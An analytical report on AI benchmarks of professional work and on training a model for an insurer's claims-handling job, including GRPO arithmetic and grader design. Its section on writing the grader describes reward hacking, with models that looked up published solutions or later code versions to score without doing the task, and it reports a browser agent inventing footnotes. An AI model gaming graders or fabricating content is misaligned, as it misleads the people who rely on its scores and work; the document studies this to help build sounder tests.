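An AI agent gets the brief and the files and must deliver the whole project. A human evaluator compares the result with the freelancer's and decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's version is acceptable and at least as good as the freelancer's. Mazeika and colleagues considered using a detailed scoring guide for each project, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. Evaluators therefore judge the project as a whole, and they agree with one another more than 94% of the time.

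The best agent at launch scored 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects, by July 2026, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5.) With a sample this small, luck could shift a score by a few percentage points either way. Astra came out two months later, so the record may well be higher by now.

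Some of the improvement came from the harness. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave the models a desktop with over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the first agent's work until it approved it or the budget ran out. Older models might also have done better with this much help, so the sixfold rise shouldn't be credited entirely to better weights.

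Cost also matters if a model has to outperform people without costing more. Fable 5 could use up to $150 of computing per project. If every project had used the full amount, each acceptable one would have cost about $950 ($150 divided by the 15.8% success rate), and someone would still have had to pick out the acceptable ones. The freelancers charged $633 on average. Most of Fable 5's projects presumably cost less than the limit, but it still isn't obviously cheaper than a person.

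### Why the two scores are so far apart

The gap appears even when the same model is tested on both benchmarks. GPT-5.2 had a win-or-tie rate of 74.9% on GDPval and an automation rate of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, a thirtyfold difference.

The length of the freelance projects probably isn't the main reason for the difference. When the Center for AI Safety grouped its projects by how long they had taken the freelancers, the models' success rate didn't fall as the projects got longer. If anything, it rose slightly. The models couldn't do some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

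Missing context isn't a good explanation either, because both tests give the model nearly everything it needs. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required contact with other people and checked that the brief and files were sufficient. GDPval puts the full context into the request, and when Patwardhan and colleagues supplied less of it, performance got worse. Having the context supplied makes both tests easier than ordinary employment, where much of the work may be finding out what the boss wants. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both tests and a third for Epoch AI, a research institute. They expect models with higher scores to be more useful, but they don't think even high scores would imply that AI could automate a digital profession from end to end, because the tasks are so well defined and self-contained.

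File formats explain more of the gap. A freelance project may call for a 3D model, an animation synchronised with a voiceover, or a dimensioned floor plan, and the agent has to use graphical software to make or even check these files. GDPval has some video and design files, but Mazeika and colleagues describe its strength as work that many professions share, like writing, web search and administration. They excluded back-end programming from their own test because evaluators couldn't easily judge it on their platform. Models are unusually good at programming, so this exclusion probably lowers their scores.

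The standard of success also differs. A GDPval grader chooses the better of two documents, so a report with a wrong figure in it can beat a professional's report that is badly organised. An evaluator for the Remote Labor Index looks for anything that would make a client refuse the work. For example, one client wanted a bathroom redesigned, with photorealistic renders. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture that might have impressed somebody comparing only the images, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model it delivered was untextured and malformed.

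The stricter standard is somewhat unfair to the AI. The freelancer's version is the reference, so it can't fail, and the evaluator knows which version is the freelancer's. A second freelancer doing the same project wouldn't always match the first, so the human score on this test would be below 100%, perhaps well below, though surely far above 16%.

Neither score measures the share of computer work that AI can do. GDPval covers that work better because OpenAI chose its occupations by total wages, while the Remote Labor Index draws on freelancers who sell work such as logos and animations online, a small and unrepresentative group of computer workers. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing the Charter's autonomy requirement, because an agent has to deliver something the client can use without anyone fixing it first.

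### The case against GDPval

Perrett and colleagues at New York University think tests like GDPval have exaggerated what models can do. They worry that a model's training data may have included the test material. This is unlikely to have affected GDPval's launch scores much, but OpenAI then published the requests and reference files for all 220 scored tasks, so developers could have trained later models on them. They also object that average scores hide how much a model's work varies between attempts at the same task. Tests that count only successes and failures also give a misspelt command the same score as a deleted database.

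To show what this leaves out, Perrett and colleagues reused a statistics contest from 2016. Teams of PhD-level statisticians had each written a program to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 simulated datasets, which they weren't allowed to see. Perrett and colleagues gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the original instructions twenty times and got twenty programs. Three didn't run. Eight had errors about as large as those of the middle-ranked human entries. Five were useless, and two of these were off by more than 100 billion standard deviations, when an effect of 0.8 would count as large. None was as good as the best human entries.

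This is good evidence that one model was unreliable at one difficult task. It doesn't undermine GDPval very much, because it uses none of GDPval's tasks and involves a much more specialised group of humans. A harness that made the model test each program on made-up data would have exposed the three that crashed, and probably the worst of the others. Perrett and colleagues anticipate this kind of objection and reply that improving the instructions would take a statistician, who would then deserve the credit. That's a fair reply to someone who wants to give the model expert guidance, but the model wouldn't need a statistician's help to test its own programs.

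Some of their supporting evidence is also out of date. They mention that frontier models answered only 10% of the questions correctly on an exam designed to keep its answers out of training data. That exam is Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI now reports scores of 57.2% for Astra and 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, both with tools.

Their strongest complaint is about the size of errors. A win-or-tie rate of 75% means that a quarter of the work is worse than the professional's. An employer needs to know whether the problem is a badly formatted table or a mistake that could lead to a lawsuit, and GDPval's headline score doesn't distinguish between them.

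### Messier assignments

Workers seldom get everything they need for an assignment in one place. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis launched AA-Briefcase to test how well models handle this. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes four simulated projects, each several weeks long, with 91 tasks in fields such as data science, product management and corporate strategy. The model has to find what it needs among nearly 2,000 files, including exports with more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, some of which contradict each other. A grader checks the result against a list of requirements, some of which are hidden in the files. Separate comparisons between models rate the analysis and the presentation.

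Fable 5 led at launch, but it met every requirement on only about three of the 91 tasks (3%). On 31 tasks, no model met more than half of the requirements. The strongest models passed about 55% of the checks that depended on the prompt alone, and about 40% of those that required five or more files. So incomplete context seems to hurt performance, an effect that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index mostly can't detect.

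In July, GPT-5.6 Sol got the highest rating of any model for presentation, but it passed only 42% of the checks, compared with 56% for Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). This is a problem for any test that asks people which document they prefer, because they may choose a better-looking document that gets more of the substance wrong.

Newer models have overtaken Opus 5 and Astra. The leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* includes models released up to November 2026. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 1,811 points, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 1,796 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 1,781. Opus 5, from July, has 1,653, and Astra isn't in the top fifteen. These ratings combine the checks with comparisons between models, so it's hard to infer how many tasks the leaders get entirely right. Artificial Analysis also runs a legal test that partly addresses Perrett and colleagues' complaint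 about error size. In that test, a document that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, meaning an important claim that the source documents don't support.

A pass rate is easier to interpret. Agents' Last Exam consists of long professional workflows whose outcomes can be verified, and Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists results on 122 tasks from 55 sub-industries. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest pass rate, 45.9%, followed by Astra with 42.6%. Gemini's average score is higher, at 77.4%, presumably because it earns partial credit on many tasks that it doesn't pass. Partial credit is worth less in an office, because somebody has to find and complete the missing work.

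AA-Briefcase also tests less sustained work than its multi-week projects suggest, because the model does each task in a separate run and never sees what it produced in earlier weeks.

### Longer work without supervision

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Researchers measure length by timing skilled people on a range of tasks, mainly in software. METR's January 2026 table put GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes. By May, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours.

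That is near the limit of what METR can measure, because it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A model with a true horizon of 20 hours and one with a horizon of 200 would be difficult to tell apart. The reliable range therefore excludes the horizons most relevant to definitions of AGI that include projects lasting months, such as METR's own.

Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for an employee, so METR publishes a second horizon at 80% reliability, which is always shorter. METR fits a curve on which the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon would be a quarter as long, or four hours. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to one, so the 99% horizon would be about ten minutes.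 The real curve may be steeper or flatter, but a model that sometimes finishes two days' work can still be unreliable at much shorter jobs.

Time horizons measured on software tasks don't apply directly to other work. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), horizons for visual computer use, meaning work through screens and clicks, were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures, but were growing about as fast. At that ratio, a five-hour horizon in software would correspond to three to eight minutes of visual computer use. The idea of a horizon doesn't fit the Remote Labor Index, where success doesn't fall with task length.

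Within software, the evidence of long independent work is impressive. In his newsletter One Useful Thing in mid-2026, Mollick describes an Epoch experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone for 14 hours and built a software package that would have taken human engineers two to 17 weeks. The computing cost $251. Mollick thinks METR's time horizons and GDPval scores are both rising faster than exponentially. GDPval's win-or-tie rate can't keep rising that way because it can't exceed 100%, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that OpenAI's models had improved on it roughly linearly.

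In early 2026, Cotra and Todd both cited shop-keeping as something models were bad at. In a simulated or real shop, a model has to order stock, set prices, refuse unreasonable discounts and still have money left months later. This is a good test of autonomy because there is no brief to follow and small mistakes add up. But their assessments predate Astra and Fable 5.2, so they shouldn't count as evidence against either.

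The Epoch article also describes the most direct test, in which a researcher at the institute tried to hand over parts of their job to AI agents. The researcher picked three tasks that Epoch's staff had done, spent 30 to 60 minutes getting agents to attempt each, and counted an attempt as a success only if the result was good enough to use.

The models failed all three tasks. Claude Code rebuilt a working interactive web page for an economic model with over forty parameters, but many of the page's predictions were wrong. Opus 4.5 wrote an article from supplied data, but after giving it about forty comments over two rounds, the researcher still thought it would be easier to start again. The last task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter, a boring job that takes about two hours. Claude's browser extension had trouble copying and pasting. ChatGPT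 Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, transferred the main text but made up the footnotes.

This was one person's judgement of three deliberately difficult tasks, and the models date from February 2026 or earlier. The publishing failure is the most likely to be out of date, since Astra is supposed to be best at operating a computer. The researcher estimated that the agents had a 5% to 10% chance of completing each task by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by dates between late 2027 and early 2029. Somebody should repeat the exercise with current models, because it covers things that a standard test leaves out, such as whether the person who has to sign the work would use it.

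### Which readings the scores support

None of these tests includes physical work, so they can't show that models meet the Charter definition if it is read to include such work. For computer work, GDPval supports the claim that released models can usually produce documents that experts rate at least as highly as a professional's, across many well-paid occupations, if someone else specifies the task, supplies the files and checks the result. This falls short of every reading in the earlier table, because those readings require a system that needs no more supervision than an employee.

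The evidence is worse for whole jobs. In July the best model on the Remote Labor Index failed about five projects in six, even with a complete brief. No test here measures a whole job, but it's hard to see how a system with that record could hold one in most of these occupations. Newer models will have improved on it, but to support claim (a) they would need to have gone from about one success in six to roughly an ordinary freelancer's record within a few months. The best pass rate on Agents' Last Exam, 45.9%, doesn't suggest that they have.

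Software might be an exception, but even if released models could already replace every software engineer in the United States, which is a generous assumption, they wouldn't be near covering half of computer work by wages. Epoch AI counts about 1.7 million such jobs with a median salary of $133,000, or roughly $226 billion a year. That is less than 8% of the roughly $3 trillion a year that workers in GDPval's 44 occupations earn.

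### When developers train for the test

A test becomes less informative once developers start training for it, and GDPval shows how a score can rise for fairly shallow reasons. GPT-5 originally left black squares in over half of the PDFs it made, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt telling the model to check its work and look at the finished pages. The squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. Customers would welcome these improvements, but the prompt did not add to the model's knowledge of subjects such as accountancy.

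The risk is greater when the grader is a program. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it until its overall acceptance rate on four older models matched the human rate of about 3%. On newer models, the judge was more lenient than human graders. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for humans, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. The judge is still useful for comparing models, because it ranked them in nearly the right order. But a developer who used it as a grader in training would often reward work that a client would send back.

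Keeping test tasks secret helps prevent developers from training on them. Mazeika and colleagues hold back 230 of their 240 projects, and Artificial Analysis holds back all 91 of its scored tasks. But a developer can still hire similar professionals to write thousands of similar tasks. If a model trained on those scored higher, the score would be accurate if vertical post-training had improved the model across the whole occupation, but would mislead an employer if the model had improved only at the kind of task that appears in tests. The score could be the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require tasks unlike the ones in training.

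The baseline for claim (b) is also harder to establish because a released model may already have had some of the practice that vertical post-training would provide. OpenAI, for example, attributes part of Astra's skill at office work to "targeted training for professional environments". Any comparison of a model before and after training for an occupation has to account for that earlier practice.

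## How a model is trained for one occupation

Suppose a home insurance company wants an AI model to handle its claims. A customer reports that a burst pipe has ruined her kitchen. The claims handler checks whether her policy covers the damage, asks for photographs and receipts, perhaps sends a surveyor, decides what to pay and writes to explain the decision. A released model might already do some of this well. If it doesn't do enough of it well, the insurer can try vertical post-training, in which the model usually learns to imitate skilled handlers and then practises in a simulated claims office.

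### Listing the tasks

The insurer first has to break the claims handler's job into tasks, each with a starting point and a result that somebody can judge. Deciding whether a policy covers a particular leak qualifies, but keeping customers happy doesn't, although handlers may spend much of the day on it. A job description would provide a quick list, but the insurer would probably get a better one by reading a few hundred closed claims and asking the handlers what they did, since many phone calls and small corrections are never recorded in the file.

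Some tasks don't suit training because experts disagree about the answer. In *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, OpenAI advises developers to check whether careful experts reach the same result when they work separately with the same information as the model. Two handlers will probably agree that the policy covers burst pipes, but they may disagree about whether the insurer should pay for new cabinets in a 15-year-old kitchen. The insurer could settle this with a depreciation table or leave such decisions to people. Leaving them out makes training easier, but they may be the decisions the insurer pays its senior handlers to make, and a model trained on the rest would have learned only part of the occupation.

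### What to try before training

Before changing any weights, the insurer should test how well the released model does with clear instructions, such as the company's claims manual, and the right documents. For larger collections of documents, the harness can use retrieval, which means searching the company's files and adding the relevant passages to what the model reads.

The data company Snowflake, in *Cortex Training*, recommends fine-tuning when better instructions and retrieval stop improving accuracy, when a firm needs very consistent output, or when a small trained model could replace a larger, more expensive one. It recommends retrieval when answers depend on information that changes often. In insurance, for example, policy wordings and building costs change often, and a model trained on last year's coverage limits might still apply them to this year's claims. Snowflake sells training,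 so its advice about when to do without it is fairly credible.

The case for training is stronger when the work involves many dependent steps. AI Central's *Own Your Intelligence* (2026), an article about a training platform from the French AI company Mistral, points out that each search in a long process is another chance to fetch the wrong document or an outdated one. Its main example is a hedge fund whose in-house quantitative languages were too specialised for retrieval, so the fund trained a model with reinforcement learning. That account comes from Mistral's head of product, whose company sells the platform. The article also cites an analyst firm's view that customer service doesn't need custom training, because general models with structured instructions handle it adequately. Claims handling has something in common with both the hedge fund's work and customer service, so the insurer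 would have to measure whether training helps.

Ordinary software can also prevent some errors outright. If the model occasionally pays more than the policy allows, training might make the mistake rarer, but a few lines of code in the harness can block every such payment.

### Collecting demonstrations and imitating them

A demonstration is a record of someone doing a task well. The insurer's old files contain thousands of decisions, but mostly not the steps that led to them. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that this is normal outside programming. Plenty of text describes most kinds of work or gives advice about it, but little records someone doing it, whereas a programmer's code is itself the work.

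The insurer could fill the gap by recording its handlers' screens and asking them to explain their choices. Collecting these demonstrations would be slow, but they would be good. Old files are far more plentiful, but a model trained on them will copy any bad habits the handlers had, such as underpaying people who don't argue.

A stronger model can also produce the demonstrations, a method called distillation. Google offers it for some open models, and Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* says the gains are smaller when the model being trained already performs nearly as well as the stronger one. Distillation could therefore give the insurer a cheap claims model. It is much less useful for improving the best model available, which has no stronger model to learn from, and claim (b) is about frontier models.

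Training on the demonstrations is called supervised fine-tuning. It works like pre-training, except that the model learns to predict what the handler wrote or did. The insurer can update every weight, or it can freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones, usually with a technique called LoRA. According to Snowflake, LoRA is faster and uses less memory, while updating every weight costs more but can raise accuracy further on difficult tasks. The insurer can also remove the weights that LoRA added to restore the original model.

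Imitation is most useful when good examples are easy to produce and good grading is hard, according to one of the 18 people Barber and Denain interviewed at AI laboratories and companies that build training environments. Imitation needs only one good attempt at a task, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts of different quality and a reliable way to tell which are better. Writing a tactful letter to a family whose house has burned down is therefore a natural task for imitation, and calculating a payment is a natural task for reinforcement learning.

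Demonstrations are also limited because skilled people seldom make the mistakes a model makes. If every demonstration shows a handler opening the right policy, the model gets no practice at noticing that it has opened the wrong one. It gets that practice by attempting the task itself.

### Building a simulated claims office

A model makes many mistakes while it practises, so the insurer needs a training environment where it can practise without affecting customers. Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* divides an environment into a world of documents and messages, copies of the software people use, and tasks with a way to check the results. In the claims office, the world would contain imaginary policyholders with emails, photographs and past claims. The software would include working copies of the claims database and the payment system.

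Companies that build training environments already make copies of office programs such as Slack, Salesforce and Gmail, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. They can combine several copies so that a task changes halfway through, for example when a message arrives asking a programmer for a new feature. The insurer could have the customer write on day three to report that the ceiling has also collapsed.

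Copies are useful because the insurer can reset them thousands of times without moving real money, but they are often bad. A laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that people commonly have AI throw together a buggy copy of a website, and that many useless environments exist as a result. If the real payment system requires a second confirmation and the copy doesn't, the model may learn to stop after the first click, score very well in training and then leave real customers unpaid. The insurer could catch some of these differences by asking experienced handlers to work in the simulation for a day and report whatever seems wrong.

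Customers are harder to simulate than software. Another model can play the policyholder, but it will probably be more patient and coherent than a person whose home is flooding. Reed raises a more fundamental objection: people reveal many of their preferences only by how they respond to real products and decisions, so even a perfect simulator couldn't supply that information before anyone had responded. He was arguing against the idea that AI systems confined to a data centre could quickly become superintelligent in every field. His objection has less force for an established insurer, which has years of complaints, appeals and lawsuits to learn from, and much of the job is applying a contract. The objection seems stronger for selling insurance than for paying claims.

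The insurer must also decide which tasks to put in the office. It could sample ordinary claims in proportion to how often they arrive, or concentrate on the kinds that the model gets wrong. Reed says that Mechanize, which builds environments, takes the second approach, with one engineer spending a week on each observed failure of a frontier model. This focuses effort on the model's weaknesses, but the model's score on those tasks is then not a reliable measure of how it would do on an ordinary week's claims.

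Even if the insurer never trains a model, the office is useful for comparing different models, instructions and harnesses on the same tasks. Will Brown, who leads applied research at the training company Prime Intellect, made this point in a 2026 talk that the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) summarised.

### Writing the grader

The grader determines what the model learns, so mistakes in it do more damage than mistakes almost anywhere else. A fixed rule can check that the payment matches the correct amount. For qualities such as clarity, another model can usually apply a rubric, or list of criteria. Senior handlers would judge better than either, but they couldn't grade the many thousands of attempts that training requires.

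OpenAI's guide includes an example in which a model answers customers' questions about a fictional company's security. Half of each score depends on choosing the correct label from "yes", "no" and "needs review". The other half comes from a second model, which rates the explanation between zero and one against a reference answer and the company's policy. The insurer could use a similar scoring system, with half the score for deciding whether to pay, refuse or refer the claim and half for the letter.

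This arrangement is flawed because a model can get half marks for a correct decision with a very poor explanation. It can also get the decision right by luck. If 80% of past claims ended in payment, a model that approved every claim would be right 80% of the time without reading any of them. OpenAI warns developers about tasks that reward lucky guesses and suggests making the answers more specific. The insurer could require the exact amount and the policy clause that justifies it, and give no credit for the letter unless both are correct. The model would then succeed less often, which can slow its learning.

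Models also find ways to score well without doing the task, a problem known as reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently ranked resistance to it as the most important quality of an environment. Their examples include models that searched for a published solution or looked up later versions of the code they were supposed to fix. The claims office could have the same flaw if the insurer built it from closed cases and forgot to delete the final payments from the database. The usual symptom is a score that rises suddenly for no good reason. Reading the highest-scoring attempts is the best way to find out why. One environment founder said it takes "many many iterations" to get a grader right.

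A grader that is hard to cheat can also miss what people care about. Reed cites a finding that the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the AI-written code that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a programming test. A letter to a policyholder could contain every required fact and still infuriate her. To detect this, the insurer could have handlers regularly mark a sample of the work without seeing the grader's scores. If the grader's average keeps rising and the handlers' doesn't, the model is learning to score higher without doing better work. Checking the grader once before training won't be enough, because it can be too lenient with later models, as the Center for AI Safety's AI judge was.

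*Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (Brown, 2026) discusses substitutes for a clean check when none exists, including AI judges, rubrics built from search results, and supervision from code changes that people have made. At an insurer, the corrections that senior handlers make to junior handlers' drafts are roughly equivalent to those code changes.

### Turning scores into better weights

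With an office and a grader, the insurer can begin reinforcement learning. One common method is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model attempts the same claim several times, and the method compares each attempt with the rest of its group. It calculates an "advantage" for attempt i:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the attempt's score, μ is the group's mean score, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

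Suppose the model attempts the kitchen claim eight times and gets it right twice. Each success scores 1 and each failure scores 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58.

| Successes out of eight | Standard deviation | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
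|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (no successes) | no signal |
| 1 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | no signal | (no failures) |

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the model handles a claim perfectly for 19 steps and then pays the wrong person, training discourages all 20 steps. Over many attempts, the penalties on good steps mostly cancel out because those steps also appear in successes, but the shared advantage still makes learning from long tasks inefficient.

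A rare success has a large advantage, so training reinforces it strongly. This helps the model improve unless the success was a lucky guess. If an insurer's grader rewarded lucky guesses, training would teach the model to guess, most strongly on the claims it usually gets wrong.

Some researchers object to dividing by the standard deviation (σ) at all. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, notes that the division favours questions that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that, with right-or-wrong scores, the GRPO update to the weights equals σ multiplied by the average change that would make successes more likely minus the average change that would make failures more likely. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the multiplier becomes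 σ². When one attempt in eight succeeds, the multiplier is about 66% of its value for an even split under GRPO, and 44% under Dr. GRPO.

So GRPO gives relatively more weight to hard tasks. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, which used 6,000 artificial tasks rather than a language model, GRPO improved performance on the hardest tasks, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. An insurer that wanted help with difficult claims might therefore prefer GRPO, if it trusted its grader.

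### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the claim. The same happens if all eight succeed, though the model then has less to learn.

A model that succeeds 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts about 92% of the time (0.99⁸), so only about 8% of its groups contain a success. The insurer still pays for the computing in the other groups. For a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1% of groups contain a success, and OpenAI says training can't get a model started on a task with a 0% success rate. This is why reinforcement learning needs a base model that is already fairly competent.

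Larger groups help up to a point. At a 1% success rate, a group of 64 has about a 47% chance of containing at least one success. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Bay and Yearick calculate that a task the model solves half the time needs a group of 11 to achieve 95% of the average update a very large group would give, while a task it solves 5% of the time needs 69. They also estimate that, on a collection of about 215,000 mathematics problems, 44% of groups of eight would give no signal because the attempts either all fail or all succeed. The DAPO method discards such groups and samples more, which improves each update but doesn't help with a claim the model never gets right.

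The insurer has other ways to raise a model's success rate above zero. It can go back to training by imitation, split a claim into smaller tasks, or have the grader give partial credit, so that eight failures no longer all score the same. Partial credit also gives the model more ways to earn points without finishing the job. The insurer can also start with easier claims and hope that the skills carry over. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because some of the 0% tasks become learnable as training proceeds. The interviewee also suggested removing tasks once their success rate reaches around 70%.

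Average test scores don't show how much of an occupation this method can teach. Claude Fable 5 has an automation rate of 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index. If it had that chance of success on every project, about 75% of groups of eight attempts at a project would contain a success, which looks like enough for training. But it may well succeed nearly every time on some projects and never on the rest, in which case reinforcement learning on whole projects would give it almost nothing to learn from. A defender of claim (b) would therefore want the success rate on each task over many attempts.

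### Testing the model and putting it to work

Before training starts, the insurer should set aside test claims, keeping them out of the training data and hidden from the people training the model. Holding back a later month, another region and a whole category of loss would show better than a random sample how the model performs on claims unlike those used in training. A random sample could split the claims from one storm between training and test, which would make those test claims near copies of the training ones. The insurer should also run the original model on the test claims, with the same harness and documents, to measure how much of any improvement came from training.

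Training can also damage skills the model already had. *The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025) notes that when language models learn new knowledge, they forget some of what they knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The insurer's model might calculate payments better but write worse Spanish, or treat an email about a change of address as a claim. The insurer would not see this from claims scores alone, so it also needs to test the model's ordinary abilities before and after training.

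GRPO normally includes a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. The penalty protects old skills but also limits new learning. Several later versions of the method drop it, and others vary its strength by subject. A claims handler needs a wide range of ordinary skills, so the insurer would probably want to keep the penalty.

If the tests go well, the insurer connects the model to its real systems through a harness. It could start cautiously by letting the model process real claims without acting on them and comparing its decisions with the handlers'. This should reveal differences between the simulated office and the real one before they cost anybody money. The insurer could then let the model pay small claims on its own and send the rest to a person. After deployment, the model's weights stay fixed unless the insurer trains it again.

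### Who can train which models

The insurer can't do most of this with the best models, because their developers keep the weights private. As of late 2026, it can train them only on the developers' terms, and OpenAI is making its terms stricter.

OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service supports only o4-mini, a reasoning model from April 2025, and the company is closing its self-service fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start from 7 May 2026, and active customers can't begin new training from 6 January 2027. OpenAI also set o4-mini's shutdown for 23 October 2026, which leaves active customers with no model to train by reinforcement after that. Models that customers have already trained work only until OpenAI retires the base model.

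Google is more open to fine-tuning, but not for its newest models. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced on 20 November 2026 that supervised fine-tuning was generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but that month's entries for the newer Gemini 4 models don't mention tuning. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Anthropic model, a version of Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024.

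Anyone can train an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights, and cloud companies now handle much of the engineering. In February 2026 AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) announced reinforcement learning for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with either fixed rules or AI judges as graders. Snowflake offers both imitation and reinforcement learning on several families of open models. Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026) reports that the cloud company Crusoe gives customers the finished weights to run wherever they like. An insurer that wants to keep its trained model for years has good reason to choose an open one, even if it starts out weaker. However, these services don't supply the tasks or a trustworthy grader,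 and AI Engineer's summary of Brown's talk describes the research and operational details as still difficult.

The laboratories apply the whole procedure to their own best models. They buy environments from specialist companies, build others themselves, and form partnerships with businesses that know a particular trade. Barber and Denain mention Anthropic's work with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI's work with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. They think it likely that such partners often help create the tasks.

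This makes claim (b) hard to test outside the laboratories. An independent researcher can train an open model for claims handling and publish everything, but a disappointing result might only mean that the base model was too weak to succeed often enough to learn. The laboratories could run the same experiment on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, but others could learn how much the training had added only if the laboratories published scores from before and after it.

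## Measuring what occupation-specific training adds

Testing claim (b), that existing weights need only vertical post-training, requires a before-and-after comparison. An evaluator tests a released model on a sample of an occupation's work, trains it for that occupation, and tests it again on work it hasn't seen, using the same harness throughout. A professional does the same work. The change in the model's score measures what the training added, and the remaining gap to the professional's score measures what is still missing.

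Several studies from 2026 compare one model before and after training, on unseen tasks and in the same harness. But they don't compare the model with professionals, so they measure its improvement much better than the gap that remains between it and them.

### Harnesses and instructions can look like training

Training looks more effective than it is if the untrained model is tested with worse software than the trained one. Mercor, a company that sells training tasks written by professionals, prepared open models for consulting, banking and legal work. Its *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) reports that the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, lacked a few programming packages and that the PowerPoint tool returned nothing even when it had worked. The engineers fixed these faults and added some help, such as a reminder to finish when the model was running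 out of room. One model's average score rose from 22.7% to 28.7% before any training. Mercor thinks a full pass through the training tasks on the faulty harness would have raised the score by about as much. If the engineers had made these changes between the tests before and after training, the gain from them would have been wrongly attributed to training.

Instructions can matter even more. The investment firm Bridgewater wanted a model to pick out the documents its analysts would find relevant. According to Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT agreed with the firm's investors only about half the time when given only a bare description of each of six tasks. Expert-written instructions raised agreement to the mid-70s, and the best reached 78.2%. Bridgewater then trained Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, on labels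 from its investors, which then agreed with them 84.7% of the time. The trained model's lead was 6.5 points over the best alternative, but it would have been about 35 points if the comparison had been with models given only the bare descriptions.

The test compares a trained Qwen model with other companies' untrained ones, so it is more useful for deciding what to buy than for measuring what training added to Qwen. It would also help to know how often two investors agree. If they agree on 85% of documents, the model is already as good as a colleague, but if they agree on 98%, it still falls well short. Bridgewater also describes this sorting as one of the simplest things its analysts do.

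### Before and after on simulated work

Surge AI, which builds training environments, has published a fairly clean test of training for a single job. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) simulates the customer support department of an online computer parts shop, with 23 tools and more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders and products. In one task, the model has to detect incompatible parts in an order, recommend a replacement and calculate the new price. Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, an open Chinese model, on 1,000 tasks and tested it on 150 held-out tasks. The model passed a task only if it met every criterion in an expert's scoring guide. Training raised its pass rate from 25.4% to 36.8%, above Claude Opus 4.5 (33.5%) and level with GPT-5.1 (36.9%).

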